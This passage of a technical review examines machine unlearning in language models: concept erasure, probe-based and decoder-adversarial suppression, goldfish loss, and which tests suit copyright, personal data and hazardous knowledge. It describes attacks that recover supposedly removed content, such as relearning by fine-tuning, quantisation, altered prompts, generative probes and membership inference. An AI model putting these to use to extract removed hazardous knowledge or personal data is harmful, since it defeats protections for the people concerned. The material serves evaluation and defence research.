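Their relearning experiments give some support to the objection. They edited the toy model so that it no longer recited its secret, then fine-tuned it on background text for 50 steps. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.0026, even though a probe still scored 1.000. (The probe was the kind that separates almost any two texts, so that score does not establish how much of the secret remained.)

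In the direct test, fine-tuning on the secret restored it in one to three steps, depending on which weights had been edited. The researchers take this as a sign that the edits had not removed the secret. But a tiny network might learn a new short sentence almost as quickly, and they report no control for this. The step counts are also hard to interpret, since the unedited model needed two steps to "recover" a secret it had already memorised.

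Even if a trace never leads to the text, it matters when the aim is a model that could have been trained without the forget set. The distilled student fails that standard, because a probe can distinguish it from a teacher that never memorised the texts. This failure does not show that the wording can be recovered.

Some tests did recover content after unlearning. Altered prompts produced complete passages, quantisation restored knowledge without new data, and generative probes produced answers that the model no longer gave. These results show that suppressing content at the output is not enough to prevent disclosure. But none of the tests used the signature, so they don't show that it made the recovery possible. In Pythia-70M, removing the probe's direction hardly affected recitation, which is a reason to doubt that the model relies on the signature to retrieve text.

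The risk also depends on what an attacker has. Altered prompts and repeated sampling require only ordinary access to the model. Generative probes require its hidden states and correct answers (320 of the 400 in TOFU). An attacker who downloads an open model can obtain the hidden states, but may not know that much of the forget set. Anyone with the weights could also try quantisation, which requires no answers.

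Researchers could test the objection by training a decoder on some of the distilled student's memorised continuations and checking whether it can recover the others, then doing the same with the teacher. If the decoder succeeded only on the student, the student's hidden states would contain the text as well as a signature. If it failed on both, the text might still be there, but the student's high probe accuracy would give no reason to expect an attacker to recover it.

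## Removing what a probe can read

The distilled student in the toy experiment kept its signature because its training objective had no term for its hidden states. A developer can instead edit the hidden states directly, or train the model against a probe. Either way, the developer needs a way to decide which part of a hidden state to remove, and the oldest procedures for this come from research on bias.

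### Erasing a fixed concept

Concept erasure removes one labelled property, such as a person's gender, from a set of vectors while otherwise changing them as little as possible. *Null It Out* (2020) presents iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which does this in rounds. A researcher trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then removes each vector's component along the classifier's weights, so that this classifier can no longer separate the groups. Several directions may each carry part of the information, so one round is often not enough, and the researcher trains a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeats the removal until new classifiers fail to predict the property.

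These rounds can remove a lot of unrelated information. *LEACE* (2023) used 20 rounds of INLP to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, a language model whose hidden states have 768 dimensions. This removed 360 of those dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. For gender, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, worked about as well against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP.

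The proof behind least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) shows why one projection can be enough. No linear classifier can beat a constant prediction if and only if every group has the same average vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group depends only on the group's average vector, so equal average vectors give equal average scores. The proof covers convex losses, such as the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises, because under these losses scores that vary around an average never do better in expectation than the average itself.

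For two groups, the LEACE edit of a vector x simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ]

where δ is the difference between the two group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ⁺ is the (pseudo-)inverse of the covariance matrix. The fraction measures how far x lies towards one group, allowing for the ordinary spread of the vectors. The edit moves x back along δ by that amount, which brings both group averages to μ. Among all edits of this linear form that make the averages equal, LEACE changes the vectors least in mean squared distance. It removes at most one direction for a two-way property, and it removed 17 for the 18 part-of-speech tags.

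To erase a concept throughout a network, a researcher fits the edit at the first layer, applies it, and then computes the hidden states needed to fit the edit at the next layer. Erasure can worsen the model's predictions if the model uses the concept. Erasing parts of speech at every layer of Pythia-160M raised its loss from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions raised it only to 0.99.

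The guarantee also doesn't rule out every linear probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that AUROC can still distinguish groups with equal averages. Suppose nine out of ten memorised texts score +1 in some direction, the tenth scores −9, and every control scores 0. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gains nothing by using this direction. Yet a memorised text scores higher than a control 90% of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 would label 95% of a balanced set correctly.

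### Why a signature is harder to erase

Unlike gender, a fixed label that researchers can attach to thousands of biographies, a memorisation signature is whatever a handful of memorised texts share, and it may differ from one kind of text to another. If memorised licences lie above their controls in some direction and memorised code lies below, the averages for memorised texts and controls can match across the whole collection while a probe still separates the two perfectly among licences. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* draws the same distinction between erasure over all the data and erasure within each group.

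The direction that separates memorised texts from controls may also change during unlearning. LEACE calculates its edit for a model with fixed weights, but unlearning changes the weights and therefore the hidden states.

Removing the probe's direction without training the model has little effect on recitation. When Rupa and Andy removed it at depth 4 of Pythia-70M, no memorised text's mean log-probability changed by more than 0.116 nats per token. They therefore developed a method that keeps updating the direction while training the model's weights.

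### Probe-geometry alignment

Probe-geometry alignment starts from the same pairs of memorised texts and controls as the leave-one-out test. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Fit a linear probe at each chosen depth d, and scale its weights to a vector ŵ_d of length one. This is the direction in which the probe currently separates the two groups.
2. For each pair i and each neutral opening c, take the last token's hidden state for the memorised text and for the control, and measure the difference between them along ŵ_d.
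3. Change the model's weights to shrink the squares of these differences, while also training on ordinary text to preserve general ability.
4. After a set number of steps, fit new probes and continue with their directions.

The loss is

L = λ_c × CE + λ × Σ_d Σ_c,i ( ŵ_dᵀ [h_d(c, memorised i) − h_d(c, control i)] )²

where CE is the cross-entropy on text the model should still predict well, h_d is the hidden state at depth d, and λ_c and λ weight the two terms. For Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy aligned depths 1 to 6 and refitted the probes every 25 steps. They trained only small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, and left the original weights in place.

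If the penalty reaches zero, the pairs no longer differ along the current ŵ_d. They may still differ along hundreds of other directions in the hidden state, and refitting the probe helps only if it finds those directions.

Alignment lowered the probability of the memorised wording, although no term in the loss does so directly. In Pythia-70M, the log-probability of the memorised texts fell by an average of 3.25 nats per token, which divides the mean probability of the correct token by about 26. Held-out text lost 0.121 nats per token and kept 88.6% of its mean probability. Deleting a single direction had changed the memorised texts by at most 0.116 nats, so the training must have altered much more than the direction the probe used. The suppression is therefore hard to attribute to removal of the signature.

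Rupa and Andy compared probe-geometry alignment with isotropic alignment, which equally penalises the difference between the two hidden states in all directions. They divided the nats lost on memorised text by the nats lost on held-out text, so a higher ratio means more suppression for the same damage. Probe-geometry alignment scored 59.4, while isotropic alignment scored at most 8.96 across four penalty weights.

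The size of this advantage depends on a very small denominator. The figure of 59.4 rests on a loss of 0.055 nats on one set of held-out text. With the set that gave a loss of 0.121 nats, the ratio is 26.9. Rupa and Andy accept that the direction of the advantage is more reliable than its size. (The 26.9 is not directly comparable with the 8.96, which comes from the first set.)

On Mistral-7B, the method performed much worse. Log-probability fell by 2.63 nats per token on memorised texts and by 0.72 on held-out text, a ratio of about 3.6. A drop of 0.72 nats roughly halves the mean probability of the correct token, which is serious damage to a language model.

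### When low accuracy looks like erasure

After alignment, the leave-one-out probe at depth 6 of Pythia-70M had an accuracy of 0.107, averaged over four training runs, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Reversing the probe's labels gives an orientation-corrected accuracy of 0.893, so the low raw accuracy does not show complete erasure.

Version 2 of the preprint presented such readings as success. Its abstract reports that alignment pushed the probe "below random chance at all four scales tested" and describes the signature as removable. A later version gives corrected figures for the same kind of test:

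| Model and depth | Raw accuracy after alignment | Corrected accuracy | Average corrected accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, depth 4 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-70M, depth 6 | 0.107 | 0.893 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 Medium, depth 21 | 0.061 | 0.939 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B, depths 24 and 28 | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.69 |

The last column gives the expected score if a coin toss decided each pair. Only Mistral-7B falls below that level, but its corrected accuracy at its most readable depth was still 0.881.

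The correction also changed the outcome of a test with six other types of probe. Version 2 reported that none of them exceeded an accuracy of 0.72 at the relevant depths of the toy model and Pythia-70M. In the later version, the highest corrected accuracies are 0.85 for the toy model and 0.93 for Pythia-70M.

Part of the reversal may come from the test itself, because the alignment penalty covers every pair, including the one later held out to test the probe. Suppose that, after alignment, three memorised texts differ from their controls by +2, −1 and −1 in some direction, so that the group averages match. The probe will then get each pair wrong when that pair is held out. If it is trained on the last two pairs, it will treat lower values as a sign of memorisation and get the first pair wrong. If it is trained on the first pair and one of the others, the average difference is +0.5, so it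 will treat higher values as a sign of memorisation and get the remaining pair wrong.

The result for GPT-2 Medium fits this explanation. With only 84 hidden states of 1,024 coordinates each, many directions separate the groups, so Rupa and Andy used a variant that needs no training. It deletes two directions, selected using the differences between the groups' averages and between their spreads. Raw accuracy fell from 1.000 to 0.061, as expected if the edit had made the averages nearly equal across the whole pool.

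If this is what happened, reversing the labels would work for the texts used in the alignment but not necessarily for other memorised texts. The corrected accuracy of 0.893 would then reflect a regularity within the pool instead of a surviving general signature. Researchers could check this by aligning the model on some memorised texts and testing the probe on others. The pool for Pythia-70M is also so small that the best corrected accuracy across depths reaches 0.929 by chance about one time in twenty. The corrected 0.893 is therefore only weak evidence that the signature survived, though the original 0.107 is no evidence that it was erased.

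### Probes that the training did not include

The alignment penalty applies only to the last token's hidden state. Rupa and Andy tested an attack that averages the hidden states of all the tokens (mean pooling) and trains a new probe on the result. The new probes reached accuracies of up to 0.955 on the aligned Pythia-70M, so information that was harder to detect at the last token was still available elsewhere.

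They responded with a multi-position variant that applies the same penalty to the averaged hidden states. A new linear probe using the same averaging scored 0.548 at depths 3 and 5 and 0.568 at depth 4, all below the average chance level for corrected accuracy. Suppression of memorised text also increased, from 3.25 to 4.84 nats per token.

Non-linear probes did better, with the strongest scoring 0.789, 0.732 and 0.702 at the same three depths. Choosing the strongest of several probes raises the score expected by chance, so these figures don't prove that a lot of information remained. At the final depth, however, the best score returned to 0.929. Rupa and Andy treat the variant as confirmation that they had found the right weakness, because its training objective averages the hidden states in the same way as the linear attack.

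Another variant deletes probe directions while the model runs and refits the probe after each deletion, much as INLP does. Four deletions at each of depths 4 to 6 of Pythia-70M lowered the targeted probe's score to 0.48, which is close to chance even if the labels are reversed. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by at most 2.9 percentage points, but the unedited model had little ability to lose. It scored 26.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, and about 52% on BoolQ and WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50%.

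Version 2 reports a similar edit with six directions, after which new probes scored 0.52 or less, without correction for orientation. The edit lowered the log-probability of the Apache licence's opening by only 0.39 nats per token, so the correct tokens kept about two-thirds of their probability. If the probe readings are reliable, the edit made the signature unreadable in a model that could probably still recite the licence. Most unlearning methods do the reverse, suppressing recitation while leaving the signature readable.

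### Aligning only the heads used for recitation

Rupa and Andy used the toy model with nine memorised continuations to test whether the same few attention heads produce both recitation and the signature, in which case targeting those heads might remove both. For each head, they ran the model on corrupted input, restored that head's original activity and measured how much of the memorised output returned. They then applied the alignment penalty only to the three most important of the 32 heads.

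The table compares this variant with the other edits and with the reference that never memorised the continuations. (The probability and perplexity for isotropic alignment come from version 2.)

| Toy model | Reported probability of memorised text | Perplexity | Highest corrected probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.98 | 1.403 | 1.000 |
| Three heads only, λ = 10 | 0.000027 | 1.380 | 0.833 |
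| Probe-geometry alignment, λ = 0.1 | 0.00067 | 1.420 | 0.811 |
| Probe-geometry alignment, λ = 10 | 0.0000081 | 1.634 | 0.778 |
| Isotropic alignment | 0.00025 | 1.40 | 0.694 |
| MEMIT, then 30 directions deleted per depth | 0.0000000017 | 8.670 | 0.656 |
| Never-trained reference | 0.0000072 | 1.404 | 0.661 |

Aligning only three heads suppressed recitation without raising perplexity, but the probe was more accurate than after full alignment. Rupa and Andy conclude that the heads responsible for recitation are not the ones that carry the signature the probe detects. Probe accuracy was between 0.833 and 0.894 for the three heads across penalty weights, and between 0.778 and 0.811 for the full method. This difference is modest and supports their conclusion only for this small network.

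The comparison with isotropic alignment is more damaging to probe-geometry alignment. Version 2 reported a highest accuracy of 0.65 for probe-geometry alignment, against 0.70 for isotropic alignment, and attributed the advantage to the method's focus on the probe's direction. After correction, the order reversed. Isotropic alignment also did slightly better on the other two measures than probe-geometry alignment with λ = 0.1. In this experiment, isotropic alignment came closer to the never-trained reference. That reference is a better target than the lowest possible accuracy, because there is no reason to expect a probe to be wrong 81% of the time on a model that never memorised the texts.

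Applying MEMIT and then repeatedly deleting directions matched the reference's probe accuracy, but perplexity rose to 8.670. With only five directions deleted at each depth, perplexity was 1.815 and probe accuracy was still 0.828.

### Training against decoders

INLP and probe-geometry alignment both target a classifier, so they cannot show whether a model still contains the content of a text. Reisizadeh and colleagues extended the idea to generative probes in a method called probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS). *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes an older erasure method, R-LACE, as a game between a linear predictor used to recover a concept and a restricted linear edit used to prevent its recovery. PARS uses decoders instead of a linear predictor, and training can change all of the model's weights.

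The decoders work at four layers. Each learns to predict the next token of forget-set text from the hidden states at its layer, and the model learns to make the decoders fail. If θ stands for the model's weights and φ for the decoders', the objective is

minimise over θ: L_f(θ) + α L_r(θ) − (β/4) × [sum of the four decoders' losses at φ*(θ)]

Here L_f is the forget loss, for which they used negative preference optimisation (NPO), L_r is the ordinary loss on the retain set, and α and β are weights. φ*(θ) is the set of best decoders for the current model. Because their loss is subtracted, training favours models for which even these decoders have a high loss.

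A decoder can always ignore the hidden state and assign every token the same probability, for a loss of about 10.4 nats per token with a vocabulary of 32,000. The best decoder's loss can't exceed that, so the model can raise it only by making the information harder to decode. If the decoders lag behind the model during training, the model can also raise their loss by changing its hidden states in ways they haven't been trained on, and a newly trained decoder might still recover the text.

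Because PARS uses NPO as its forget loss, a comparison with NPO shows roughly what the decoders add. On both benchmarks, lower scores mean less recovered material:

| Test | Original model | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, questions answered | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, within 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
| TOFU, after relearning | n/a | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| MUSE-News, continuing articles | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
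| MUSE-News, continuing articles after relearning | n/a | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News, questions | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE-News, questions after relearning | n/a | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE-News, within 64 samples | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |

On TOFU, PARS reduced the share of questions the model answered, but it had no advantage over NPO after relearning. The claim of "perfect" forgetting on this benchmark in the paper's introduction conflicts with the score of 13.0, or 52 of 400 questions.

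PARS showed its clearest benefit on MUSE-News after relearning, where it scored 26.8 for continuing articles, against 39.5 for SURE, the best of the other methods, and 41.3 for SAM. This is an improvement over SAM of about 35%, and the improvement for questions is about 10%. The paper's text gives 61% and 19%, but its own results do not support those figures. PARS kept about as much ability on the retain set as NPO did, so general damage probably does not explain the slower relearning. However, the test stopped after 75 steps and had no comparison model that had never been trained on the articles, so it cannot show whether the articles were gone or only took longer to restore.

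PARS also passed the test on the question about the stag party that Paul O'Grady hosted. The model answered 2012, and a decoder at layer 28 produced "2 Silicon Valley techies" instead of 2005. But PARS had trained against layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 on this benchmark, so a stronger test would focus on other layers.

One of the TOFU results resembles the reversed probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues ran a membership test called Min-K%++, which measures how improbable a text's least likely tokens are compared with the model's alternatives. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. The researchers count a lower score as better, but a model never trained on these biographies would probably not give ordinary English sentences such low scores. An attacker looking for unusually low scores might therefore identify the forget set more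 easily after PARS than before. Scoring a model that was never trained on the biographies would show how far PARS had overshot.

The extra decoders added about two hours of training on each benchmark, and memory use rose by 50% on TOFU and 15% on MUSE-News.

### Removal relative to the probes tried

LEACE's guarantee covers every linear predictor, but only for the distribution it was fitted to and for convex losses. Probe-geometry alignment and PARS have no guarantee that broad. Their results show what particular probes recovered at particular layers, and the mean-pooled attack on Pythia-70M shows how much a small change to the probe can affect the result.

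Training against a probe may also encourage the model to encode the same information in another form. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under linear constraints would learn non-linear encodings instead. The multi-position results are consistent with such a shift, since non-linear probes scored well above the linear one at the depths where alignment worked best. But the non-linear probes could also have scored higher before alignment, so the comparison does not establish that training changed the encoding.

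Testers can make a claim of removal more credible by training new probes of several kinds after the edit, at every layer and on texts that the edit did not use, but they cannot test every possible probe. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect vectors against all non-linear probes without destroying other useful information, unless it is known in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a hidden state could contain the information in encrypted form, and every feasible probe would fail even though nothing had been removed.

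## Which kind of removal a purpose requires

A request to remove a book from a model can mean several things. The publisher may want the model to stop reproducing the text. A person described in the book may want no trace of their details left in the model, and a safety team may want the model to lose what the book teaches. Removal can meet one of these requests without meeting the others, so each needs its own test.

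### Wording and facts

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores wording and facts separately. It measures wording by giving the model the opening of a passage and comparing the model's continuation with the original. The score depends on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For facts, it uses questions that GPT-4 wrote from excerpts of the text and scores the answers in the same way.

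The two scores overlap a little in what they measure. For example, the correct answer to a question about what Aunt Petunia tells her son in a Harry Potter book is a quotation, "There's more in the frying pan".

Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the Harry Potter books and a fan wiki about them, and trained the same base model on the wiki alone for comparison. One unlearning method they tested, Who's Harry Potter, trains a copy of the model further on the books, then lowers the probability of tokens that the copy favours more than the original does.

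| Model | Wording of the books | Questions about the books | Questions about the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |

The model never trained on the books scores 28.9 on questions about them, perhaps because the wiki contains some of the answers, so complete removal would not bring the score to zero. Relative to that model, Who's Harry Potter removed about 96% of the excess score for reproducing the books' wording but only 12% of the excess for answering questions about them. NPO removed both excesses, but the model could no longer answer questions about the wiki either.

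These are averages, so they do not show that the model lost the wording of a particular passage but kept its facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) comes closer to showing this, using questions from TOFU such as one that asks for the full name of an invented author born in Kuwait City on a given date. Unlearning strongly suppressed the model's usual answer sentence. But when the researchers supplied that sentence up to the name, the model still gave the correct name in most cases, with a reported leakage score of 0.9.

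*DUSK* (2025) similarly found that most of the unlearning methods tested reduced overlap with the original text, but the models could still answer questions whose answers appeared only in the forgotten documents. The researchers stopped each method once the model's knowledge of other documents fell below a set level, so stronger unlearning might have removed more of the facts, along with more of that other knowledge.

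Conversely, a model that fails questions about a fact may still retain its wording. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact after another by repeating statements of each. The model ended up answering none of the test questions about some early facts correctly, but the statements of those facts kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training.

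### Related text outside the forget set

Questions about a book stay close to its contents, so they can miss other things a model may have learned from it. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-level unlearning, which should produce a model that behaves as if it had never trained on certain documents, from knowledge-level unlearning, which should remove everything the model could have learned from them.

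In a first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12 fantasy novels and related fan fiction, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. A membership test rated sentences from that novel's fan fiction as less forgotten the further their hidden states were from the novel's. But the model had also been trained on the fan fiction, which was not in the forget set, so the test may have been correct to still detect it as training data.

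Their main experiment avoids this problem by generating new sentences:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set.
2. Rewrite sentences from the forget set, favouring wording that the copy finds more probable and moving the hidden states away from those of the real sentences.
3. Keep a sentence only if fine-tuning raised its probability by more than it did for the bottom quarter of the forget set.

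Applying seven common measures of unlearning to 18 unlearned models gave 126 comparisons between the forget set and the new sentences. In 77 of them (61.1%), the averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. The new sentences appeared less forgotten in 68 of these cases and more forgotten in nine.

The result was most consistent for a novel published after the models were trained, where 38 of 42 comparisons differed, all in the same direction. For WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biological knowledge, 22 of 42 differed, and in seven of those the new sentences appeared more forgotten than the original data.

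A good score on the forget set thus doesn't reliably predict the score on related text. It is less clear that the models retained knowledge from the forget set. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel could make the new sentences more probable because they share its style or vocabulary, and they might also be easy for any model to predict. Comparing the scores with those of a model never trained on the novel would separate these explanations, but Jia and colleagues left out measures that need such a model because retraining is too expensive.

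### Preventing recitation during training

Developers can also try to keep a model from memorising wording in the first place. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, do this by leaving some tokens out of the training loss:

L = −(1/|G|) × Σᵢ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 0 for a token left out of the loss and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens included. In the main setting, one token in four is left out. The model still uses these tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them at that point in the passage. When it generates the passage, it has to predict them from general patterns in language, and after a wrong prediction its output usually diverges from the original.

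The gaps must fall in the same places each time the passage appears, or the model would eventually learn every token. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which converts the preceding 13 tokens into a number that determines whether to leave out the next one.

A model that has to guess some of a passage's tokens is much less likely to reproduce the whole passage, even if each guess is usually right. If a model gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999, it reproduces a 256-token passage with a probability of 77.4%. If it has to guess every third token and gives the right one a probability of 0.95, the 77.4% falls to 1.06%.

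In a deliberately extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word when trained with the ordinary loss, and none when trained with the goldfish loss.

Apertus, a family of open Swiss models described in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), uses a variant of this loss at a much larger scale. The developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a collection of out-of-copyright books, into the training data up to 128 times. They measured overlap between the originals and the models' 500-token continuations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages it had not seen and 0.188 on those it had seen 128 times.

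Greedy decoding made the model's text very repetitive, which might have hidden memorised wording. Random sampling made the text as varied as real books, but the overlap after 128 exposures was still only 0.180.

No matching version of Apertus was trained with the ordinary loss, but *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compares the ordinary and goldfish losses on smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4.

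The method fails when copies of a text differ slightly. Of 10,672 Gutenberg passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all came from works such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appear in many places on the web. Different line breaks change the hash and therefore which tokens are left out, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens left out of another.

Much less is known about the facts these models learn. Hans and colleagues measured how similar in meaning their models' continuations were to the original Wikipedia text. The goldfish model scored 75%, compared with 97% for a normally trained model and 5% for a model that had not seen the articles. They conclude that the goldfish model retains knowledge and may produce paraphrases. But some of the similarity could come from short memorised fragments, since the model was still trained to predict three-quarters of the tokens.

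Neither team's memorisation tests included questions about the texts' contents. Hernández-Cano and colleagues could run such a test fairly easily, because they also set aside Gutenberg passages that they did not insert. Asking the model about both sets would show how many facts it learned from books it cannot recite.

### Matching tests to purposes

| Purpose | What should be absent | Most relevant evidence |
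|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Protected wording, including close copies | Extraction tests with matched controls |
| Personal data | Details about a person and, in sensitive cases, any sign that the model trained on them | Extraction and membership tests, compared with a never-trained reference |
| Hazardous knowledge | The ability to give dangerous help in any wording | Relearning tests, supported by generative probes |

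### Copyright

Copyright generally protects how a work is expressed and leaves its facts free to use. A model that answers questions about Harry Potter but cannot recite the books may therefore raise little copyright concern, although close paraphrase can still be a problem.

Two courts reached different conclusions in November 2025 on whether a model itself contains a copy. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs it had trained on. A week later, in GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court held that the model contained reproductions of German song lyrics, because it could output them in response to simple prompts. The cases concern different kinds of model, and both are first-instance judgments, so higher courts may take another view.

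Under the Munich court's reasoning, successful extraction is evidence about the model as well as its output. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised book passages that no realistic number of sampling attempts would produce. Such passages may therefore bear on whether the model contains the book, even though users are very unlikely to receive them.

A memorisation signature adds little for this purpose because it contains no wording. A generative probe that produced long passages from held-out parts of a book would be more relevant, but its decoder would need the same controls as an extraction test. Comparison with a reference model that was never trained on the book helps to rule out text that a model could predict without having memorised it.

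None of these tests can rule out that some prompt will produce the text. The courts must decide whether stored probabilities amount to a copy.

### Personal data

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, set out a stricter standard in its Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk of someone extracting the data from the model or obtaining it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and the opinion lists membership inference among the attacks to test.

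Extraction tests are still relevant, but personal details are often short. A random phone number is hard to guess, so even a few correct digits in a row can be strong evidence of memorisation. Tests for a person's city or occupation need careful controls for guessing, because these details are much easier to guess.

Sometimes the mere presence of a record in the training data is sensitive. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has unlearned a patient's record. An attacker who can tell that the record was in the training data may learn that the patient has a particular disease. A memorisation signature could be enough to show that the record was there.

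Preventing a model from reciting passages does not stop an attacker from identifying which passages it trained on. In one of Hans and colleagues' tests, an attacker identified 88.5% of the passages a goldfish model had trained on, while wrongly flagging 0.1% of others. With ordinary training, the attacker identified 99.75%.

Lee and colleagues measure the leak by how well an attacker can separate the forget set from similar unseen text. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the two are indistinguishable, while 0 and 1 both mean perfect separation, in opposite directions. Their score compares the unlearned model with the never-trained reference:

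privacy leakage = (AUROC of unlearned model − AUROC of reference) / AUROC of reference

On news articles, the original model's AUROC was close to 0 and the reference model's was 0.47. After NPO combined with training on the retain set, the leakage score was 105.8%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97. Unlearning had made the articles so improbable that they were almost as easy to detect as before.

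Another difficulty is that people request deletion at different times. When Lee and colleagues made a model unlearn four batches of news articles in succession, its usefulness on other text tended to fall with each batch.

The natural standard for deleting a particular record is a reference model trained without that record. A model that matches the reference may still contain data about the person, because the reference may have learned the same details, such as an address, from another website. Tests also cover only known attacks, so they can support a judgement that the remaining risk is insignificant but cannot prove that it is zero.

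### Hazardous knowledge

Instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous when reworded, so an extraction test that looks for the original wording is a poor measure of the risk. Multiple-choice questions measure it better, but a model can fail them and still contain information that a generative probe recovers.

If a model's weights are public, users can also change the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assume that further training can undo any safety measures built into an open model, so they filtered their data before training. Some unlearning methods would be even easier to undo. In Lee and colleagues' implementation, Who's Harry Potter adjusts probabilities while the model generates text and leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone with the weights could skip the adjustment.

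Relearning tests give the most direct evidence of whether removal holds against such users. A good test fine-tunes the model on material that does not contain the answers. It also gives the attacker a realistic amount of data and computing power, and includes attempts that need no training, such as quantisation. Generative probes can reveal that information is still present, but a low score from one probe does not mean that fine-tuning will fail to recover it. This is also true of models trained against probes, as with PARS or probe-geometry alignment.

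A reference model that never saw the forget set has a different use for dangerous knowledge than for personal data. Jia and colleagues point out that the forget set may be only a partial sample of the knowledge developers want to remove, with similar information elsewhere in the training data. The reference might then still be dangerous, and matching it would not be enough. It is more useful as a baseline for how much training it takes to regain a dangerous ability. If the unlearned model needs 50 training steps and the reference needs 5,000, the unlearned model has kept something that helps it relearn.

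Outsiders may struggle to check any of these results, because developers cannot safely publish a forget set about biological weapons. Jia and colleagues warn that a developer could report results only for the examples that give the best scores. An independent tester with access to the full set would reduce that risk. Even then, a failed attack shows only that recovery takes more resources than the tester used, and a better-funded attacker or a new technique might still succeed.
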